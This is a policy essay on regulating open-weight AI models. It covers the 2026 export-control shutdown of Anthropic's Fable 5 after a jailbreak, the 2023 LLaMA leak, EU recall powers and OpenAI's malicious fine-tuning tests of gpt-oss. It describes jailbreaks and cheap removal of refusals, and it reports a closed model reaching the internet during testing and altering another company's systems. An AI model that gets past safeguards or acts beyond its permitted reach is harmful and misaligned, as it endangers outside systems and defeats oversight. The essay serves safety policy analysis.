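The argument that open release lowers the overall risk is a good one where defences keep pace, but this has to be shown for each kind of harm. Tse and colleagues accept that it holds only if defences spread faster than open models improve and attackers obtain them. A regulator who looks only at the latest release can't tell whether defences are spreading fast enough.

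The regulator would see the cumulative increase in risk if it compared each release with a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in July 2024. If the limit were 50% above that baseline, the ninth model in the table would be the first to exceed it.

How to respond when the limit is reached is less obvious. Blocking the ninth model wouldn't undo the other eight, and its developer could fairly complain of being penalised for other developers' releases. Foreign developers might also have used up most of the allowance. A fixed baseline is therefore more useful as a warning about the whole field than as a test for one model. The government could respond to that warning by spending more on defences or requiring longer closed windows for every later release.

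NTIA's thresholds could have worked this way if officials had set them in advance and not changed them. But NTIA also wanted the marginal risks to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits before the government acted, so the decision would again depend on a comparison that changes over time.

Tse and colleagues use both kinds of baseline. They would suspend any release that crosses certain "red lines", and they ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with the heaviest testing for models that exceed them and lighter checks for those well below. As closed models improve, an open model with a given level of ability would need fewer checks each year, even if society had become no better at coping with it.

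### Monitoring since 2024

NTIA was counting on the US AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department that planned to test leading models before and after release. The institute survived the change of administration, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A year later Congress had still not formally authorised it. The center works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

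The government built part of what NTIA wanted. It has a centre that works with the developers of the strongest closed models, the intended source of early warnings, but the arrangement depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a broader review. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out using the process to create a compulsory licence.

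The administration finished the detailed framework at the start of August and discussed it with companies on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the text was still unpublished in September. Public information about the framework's scope comes mostly from unnamed people, whose accounts seem to conflict. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that open models from American companies were exempt, while the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasised the exemption of Chinese ones.

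Ramkumar's sources said that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, which leaves out open models from both the US and China. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report that cites Axios, also says the review applies only to closed models. All open-weight models are therefore probably exempt, but outsiders cannot confirm this until the White House publishes the framework.

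The administration made the exemption because it doesn't want to slow American developers while Chinese companies publish freely, and a voluntary American review would have little influence on Chinese companies. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Someone who trusts that policymakers will have time to act before open models catch up with closed ones could add that tests of the best closed models already give warning of what open models will do later.

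The government can test an exempt open model only after its developer has published the weights, unless the developer volunteers it for earlier testing. The review therefore gives officials an early look only at models that a developer could still withdraw after release. NTIA had wanted some open models tested before publication as well.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, sees no sense in letting Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 skip the review just because Meta plans to publish its weights. During security testing, the earlier version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems.

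He also answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. People can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards too, he says, and that is no reason to leave them out. This is sound, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. A reviewer who tests an open model only with its refusals intact learns little about the version a criminal would run, so the tests would also have to include a version with the refusals removed.

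### Bills in Congress

Congress has so far done more to promote open models than to monitor them. In early September 2026 it advanced Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage people to adopt American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls this a double standard. The complaint is self-interested but has some force, because a model with dangerous abilities is no easier to recall when its developer is American. Other officials have considered restricting Chinese models directly.

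Broader safety legislation is moving slowly. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and give it $100 million a year for three years. Before releasing a model, large developers would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they found. Independent auditors would check on them every six months. These duties would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company could publish a powerful open model without meeting them.

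The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety duties are now in the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in another committee. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be ready for a floor vote in December.

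Another House bill, unveiled in July after the break-in at Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). For an open model, this power would reach copies held by American hosts but not those on private machines.

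## A closed model switched off in June 2026, and a leaked one that could not be

In June 2026, a month before that bill appeared, the US government used export law to force a company to switch off two closed AI models. They went offline the same evening. When someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on the internet in March 2023, Meta got some copies removed but couldn't recall the model.

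### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly.

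Anthropic had since built stronger safeguards. It trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look harmful. It set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and AISI, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but Anthropic warned that people would probably find narrower ones.

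Amazon's researchers soon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's security team reported this to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026).

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) notes that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed online.

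The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of US export controls to regulate an AI model. The Commerce Department required a licence for any "export" of the models, but Fable 5's users only send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, and the weights stay where they are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, asks whether such access counts as an export. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

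Officials gave two accounts of the suspension's purpose. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. According to the same report, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible. Later events fit Sacks's account better, because the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix.

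On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the removal of the controls.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

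The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

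- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The first point applies the idea of marginal risk to a jailbreak instead of a release. If companies and officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the score.

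### What the shutdown achieved and what it cost

One company cut off every Fable 5 user within hours, repaired the safeguard and restored the service. Its control was complete except over the answers that the model had already given.

It is much less clear that the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese line of open-weight models, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the marginal share (m in the worked example) was close to zero for this jailbreak, because the government had removed an ability that people could get elsewhere.

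Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. By its account, the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could reply that a jailbreak found within days of launch was a warning of worse ones to come. Anthropic described the underlying model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because a failure of the safeguards could do so much harm, a short suspension to check them was defensible, even if this jailbreak was minor.

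Users had no time to prepare. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* describes how the programmer Simon Willison logged a last successful request before the service began returning errors. Vercel, which routes other businesses' requests to AI models, told customers it didn't know whether access would ever return. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses could have depended on it yet, and withdrawing a model after a year of use would be far more disruptive.

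The order also took a tool away from defenders. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although they could still use Anthropic's other models.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, object that a ban on foreign nationals locks American laboratories' own engineers out of their best models. They estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. Some of them will have become US citizens, so the order would have covered a smaller share, but still many people.

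The government's methods drew criticism even from people who want it to have this power. Transformer argued that the most dangerous models probably do need official approval, but that this decision followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after customers had started using the product. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether safety was the real motive. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. (The European Union's AI Act provides a power to order a model withdrawn.)

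The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Limiting access at the start spares customers from suddenly losing a model they already use.

### Did the shutdown push people towards open models?

Several people said at the time that it did. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music software company, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise it was "almost like a drug", and that the episode was a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Another founder, Oren Michels, said a product that depends on one model becomes much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear.

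China's Z.AI released the open GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders. Within days, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, promoted a new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The order may explain the marketing, but it can't explain why GLM-5.2 existed, because companies take months to build a model like that.

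The usage figures don't settle the matter either. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the order came on 12 June, so most of the fall probably happened before it. Price is a likelier cause, since Dawn reports that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive.

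The evidence suggests that the shutdown gave some customers a new reason to want a model that nobody could take away, and that sellers of open models were quick to use it. Nobody has shown how many customers switched because of the shutdown.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

LLaMA was a set of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. LLaMA was therefore only partly closed, since people outside Meta had copies.

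This arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another, so no central server holds the only copy and no single company can stop the sharing. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

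A leak of this kind needs only one careless or dishonest recipient. Suppose that each approved researcher has a 1% chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. With 100 researchers, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. With 500 researchers, it is less than 1%. (The 1% is invented, but the problem grows with the number of recipients whatever the true figure is.)

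The link spread quickly, and CyberScoop found that LLaMA was soon available through several torrents. Someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to LLaMA's own page on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. Engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and told reporters that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

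*Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta began sending takedown requests. By the following week at least one of these copies was offline. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. Other users had copied the project hundreds of times. Meta's agent said that most of these copies broke the same rules as the original, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403.

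Those requests made LLaMA harder to find on two popular sites, but they couldn't remove it from the torrents or from anyone's computer. Their legal basis was also uncertain, because it isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

Three months later, on 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a letter with nine questions. They asked what Meta had done to assess the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved, and how it had tried to prevent the files from spreading. They also asked whether Meta was tracking misuse, whether it had considered offering LLaMA only through an API, and when it believed a model should be kept from the public. They did not ask Meta to recall LLaMA, and wrote that it would "always be available to bad actors".

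The senators credited open source with improving research, safety and competition, but said that Meta should have expected the leak and seemed to have done little to prepare for it. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, and in July 2023 it published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

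### Whether anyone traced harm to the leak

When the leak became public, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Kapoor and Narayanan replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, yet there seemed to be no documented cases. They were writing about language models in general, only days after the leak, and they excluded spam websites and students who cheated.

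By June the senators could name two problems involving LLaMA. People had used it to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Alpaca, a chatbot Stanford had built from it, had given false and troubling answers. The more serious abuse in their letter involved other models. People used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make fake pornography of real people, and they used ChatGPT, a closed service, for fraud and malicious software.

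These accounts don't trace a serious crime to the leak, but they cover only the first three months after it. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues still knew of no criminals who had successfully used open models to find software flaws. Other misuse could easily have gone unnoticed, since a scam email written with LLaMA isn't labeled as such. Criminals also had less reason to use the leaked model once Llama 2 was available.

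LLaMA's limitations also help explain the lack of evidence. Meta hadn't trained it to hold a conversation, and most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version. But the second-smallest version needed only a single specialised chip, which cost a few dollars an hour to rent. A scammer could afford that, as could the many researchers and hobbyists who wanted to adapt the model for legitimate purposes. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, warned that the leak would make companies trust academics less and be less willing to share their work.

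### Comparing the two

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | LLaMA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act? | Anthropic controlled the service, and the government could give it orders | Meta could only send requests to websites, and nobody controlled the private copies |
| How fast? | The same evening | GitHub acted on the llama-dl notice 18 days after the leak |
| How completely? | All new use stopped, though earlier answers remained | Some pages disappeared, while torrents and private copies remained |
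| At what cost? | Every customer lost both models, and defenders lost a tool | The takedowns cost ordinary users little, but the leak damaged trust between companies and researchers |

Anthropic and the government took 18 days to agree on a fix and bring Fable 5 back. The LLaMA model was still circulating 18 days after it leaked, while GitHub was removing copies of a download tool.

Stanford's Alpaca chatbot shows the same difference on a small scale. The university could take the chatbot offline because it ran the service, but that had no effect on the LLaMA weights the chatbot was built from.

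Both cases offer some comfort to people who favour open models. After the first major leak, no one at the time documented the wave of crime that some had predicted. In 2026 the government switched off a model over an ability that, according to Anthropic's evidence, several others already had. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have lost it to that mistake.

But LLaMA is a poor guide to what would happen with a much stronger model. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived. The new classifier wouldn't have restricted those copies, because it runs on Anthropic's servers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so anyone who removed Fable 5's trained refusals would have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners.

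Regulating after the fact can work for a closed model, at least when the model is new and its developer complies. But each sudden or poorly explained shutdown gives customers another reason to move to models that no one can switch off. A government that wants to keep its power to shut models down therefore has good reason to publish its thresholds in advance and to act, where it can, before a model goes on sale.

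## The EU AI Act's power to order a model withdrawn

The US government took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 by applying export law to it. The European Union's AI Act includes a power written for this purpose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task), and fine the developer if it doesn't comply. These rules also cover open-weight models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

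### What open models are spared

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for the developer of any general-purpose model: keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. Such a developer also doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, open-weight models licensed only for research or non-commercial use don't qualify for these exemptions.

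The exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk". According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an open-source licence is then not enough to excuse the developer. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. According to *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, the law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

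A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learned from). The figures below use the sizes that Meta and DeepSeek published.

| Model | Parameters active for each token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
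| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

All three exceed 10^23 operations, which EUbusiness gives as the guidelines' cut-off for a general-purpose model. Only Llama 3.1 exceeds 10^25. DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models, yet it used a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but first it has to notice the model and make the case. (All three models were on the market before 2 August 2025, so they benefit from a transition period that WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) mentions. It runs until August 2027.)

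The definition of systemic risk creates another gap because it depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An open model a year behind the best closed ones might not meet that definition, even if it has all the capabilities that made last year's best model worrying. The fixed compute threshold only partly closes this gap.

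### Who answers for a modified copy

Under the 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly half a million times less than that threshold. Someone who did this could republish the result without becoming responsible for it as a model developer, though other laws may still apply. If the systemic-risk duties had applied, Meta would have had to consider such tampering before release, but it doesn't control the altered copy.

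The rule spares thousands of small companies from filing paperwork on models they have only adapted, but it also leaves nobody with a continuing duty to manage the risks of the version a criminal is most likely to want.

### From a question to a recall

In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the AI Office's powers form a sequence. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and then request measures. The last power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer:

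- comply with its ordinary duties
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Although the Act calls it a "request", a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* confirms. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it.

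In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first choice, with formal powers such as recall held in reserve. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Developers also have the procedural rights set out in an older product-safety regulation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page notes. These rights normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

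Anthropic had no such period in June 2026 and would have benefited from one. But people can keep downloading an open-weight model while the lawyers reply, and news of a possible recall would encourage them to hurry. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded 3 million times a month, which is about 1.4 million downloads in two weeks. Many of those would be repeat or automated downloads, but a single download is enough to give a dangerous group the model.

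The Act also doesn't define withdrawal or recall for models. It defines them only for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from becoming available further along the supply chain. Recalling it means trying to get it back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions require only that a measure aim at these results, so a developer might comply by making a serious attempt that fails. The Act's definition of "deployers" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the Commission applied the same definition to models, a recall wouldn't be aimed at people running a copy at home for private use.

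### What an order could reach

Suppose that the Commission finds that an open-weight model can plan attacks on power stations, and requests a recall three months after publication.

| Target | Can the EU reach it? | Legal basis or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service and download page | Yes | Article 93 applies directly to the developer |
| Later versions by the same developer | Yes, if they come from the same original training run | The guidelines treat these as one model, while a newly trained successor would need its own order |
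| Libraries and companies that host the weights | Not through Article 93 | The developer can ask them to remove the files, and the EU's Digital Services Act may apply |
| Products that European businesses have built on the model | Some of them | National authorities can act against AI systems that break the Act's rules |
| Private copies | No | Nobody has a list of them or a way to disable them |
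| Servers abroad | Only if they serve customers in the EU | Their owners can ignore an order that has no force where they operate |

Hosts matter most here, but Article 93 covers providers, meaning those who develop a model and put it on the market under their own name. A host that only stores someone else's files is not a provider. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that knowingly keeps illegal content can lose its protection from liability, but no court has decided whether weights become illegal content when their developer is ordered to withdraw them. Large hosts would probably cooperate anyway. A volunteer who shares the files by torrent has less reason to cooperate. The AI Act also counts supplying a model as "making available on the market" only when it is part of a commercial activity.

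Authorities' powers over finished products depend on the type of product. The European Commission's *Article 83* page describes how national authorities can withdraw or recall high-risk systems with formal failings, such as missing documentation. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest, although a ban on systems that generate sexual-abuse imagery starts a year sooner. A company that uses the recalled model to summarise meetings would probably fall outside both the high-risk rules and the ban.

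### What the Code of Practice adds before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and steers developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use the model. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that can withstand attempts to fine-tune them away, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model, but the Code doesn't set a separate, heavier list of tests for open models.

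That standard is demanding if taken seriously, since people have already removed the refusals from so many open models. A developer that can't meet it would have to show that the model is safe without refusals, perhaps because it lacks the dangerous knowledge. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the French company Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, signed the Code, while Meta did not. Meta must still comply with the Act and find another way to prove that it does.

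### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

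Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about twenty. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Chinese recipients probably included developers of open-weight models. The Commission hasn't published a full list, so outsiders can't tell which models it asked about. The safety questions covered how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. The developer of an open model can answer that only for its own service.

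The Commission has not announced an Article 93 order against any model, open or closed. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports on an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

The EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, and so is the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The research centre didn't have to negotiate special access with the developers, but it tests the models only after they are published.

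### California's shutdown clause

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

Developers of open models objected that the clause would in effect forbid them to publish their models, because they could never shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it, and in the final text a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives only where the developer controlled them. A developer could publish the weights and still satisfy the clause by switching off its own copies.

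The amendment resolved the objection to the shutdown clause, but developers still had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Those derivatives included fine-tuned copies, and responsibility for a copy moved to the person who modified it only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Developers therefore feared that the state would sue them over changes they couldn't prevent. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might later disappear.

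Supporters could reply that reasonable care does not require a guarantee, and that a developer who publishes a powerful model should expect people to modify it. That standard is fair for foreseeable tampering, such as removing a model's refusals, but it is harder to apply to an ability that someone adds two years later with new data.

The two best-known state laws since then, California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't contain a shutdown duty, and they let developers decide whether to publish weights.

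### A remedy or a threat

Article 93 can be a slow remedy for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it has to work mainly as a threat that makes developers more careful before they publish. Virkkunen described the aim when she said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports.

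The strength of the threat depends on the developer. In an invented example, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. If it sees a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, and a 50% chance of the maximum fine if it is, the expected fine is €1.5 million. If publishing six months earlier is worth €5 million, the fine alone won't make the company wait, though losing European customers might. A foreign laboratory with no money or customers in the EU has little to fear from either.

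A developer can also respond by publishing a model but excluding Europe from its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Such a clause may deter European companies from using a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the files. No developer has publicly said it kept a model's weights private because of Article 93.

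The Commission's best opportunity to use this power may come before a developer releases an open model's weights. Its authority over an unreleased model is uncertain, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. But according to a passage of the preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model counts as being on the market once its developer offers it through the developer's own product. If the developer does this before releasing the weights, the AI Office could evaluate the model and the Commission could restrict it in the meantime, provided there is enough time. Kimi K3's weights were due eleven days after the model launched, which is less than the ten working days a developer usually has to respond.

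## OpenAI's gpt-oss, tested in its most dangerous form before release

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a new model's weights about a week before it was due. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed more time for safety tests. Gizmodo quotes him explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as writing that the model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

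OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August, 25 days after Altman's post. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as the company's first open model since GPT-2. The larger of its two versions runs on a single high-end chip and the smaller on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Before publishing either, OpenAI's researchers deliberately made the larger model more dangerous and measured what it could then do.

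### Why test a model without its safeguards

Developers of open models have usually reported how often the finished model refuses dangerous requests. But Casper and colleagues confirmed in March 2026 that the safeguards in current open models are easy to remove, so the version that matters is one that a capable person has stripped of its refusals and trained further.

One of OpenAI's tests consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above OpenAI's rough estimate of an expert's score, about 20%. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Developers who judge danger only by refusals will therefore underestimate it most in their strongest models.

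In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general capability. They then trained one version further in biology and another in hacking, and let both use a web browser. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far from a worrying level there.

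OpenAI considered misuse by someone who has technical skill, relevant data and perhaps a few million dollars for computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this person, it used its own best training methods, which few criminals could match.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the retrained model reached "High", a level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of the open models people could already download. It gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little after publication.

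For comparison, the researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

### What the retrained model could do

The table combines the biology results from the paper and the model card.

| Test | Expert scores | Retrained gpt-oss-120b | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
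| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts | Below o3, level with the open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| Correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% on a stricter measure | Below both | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
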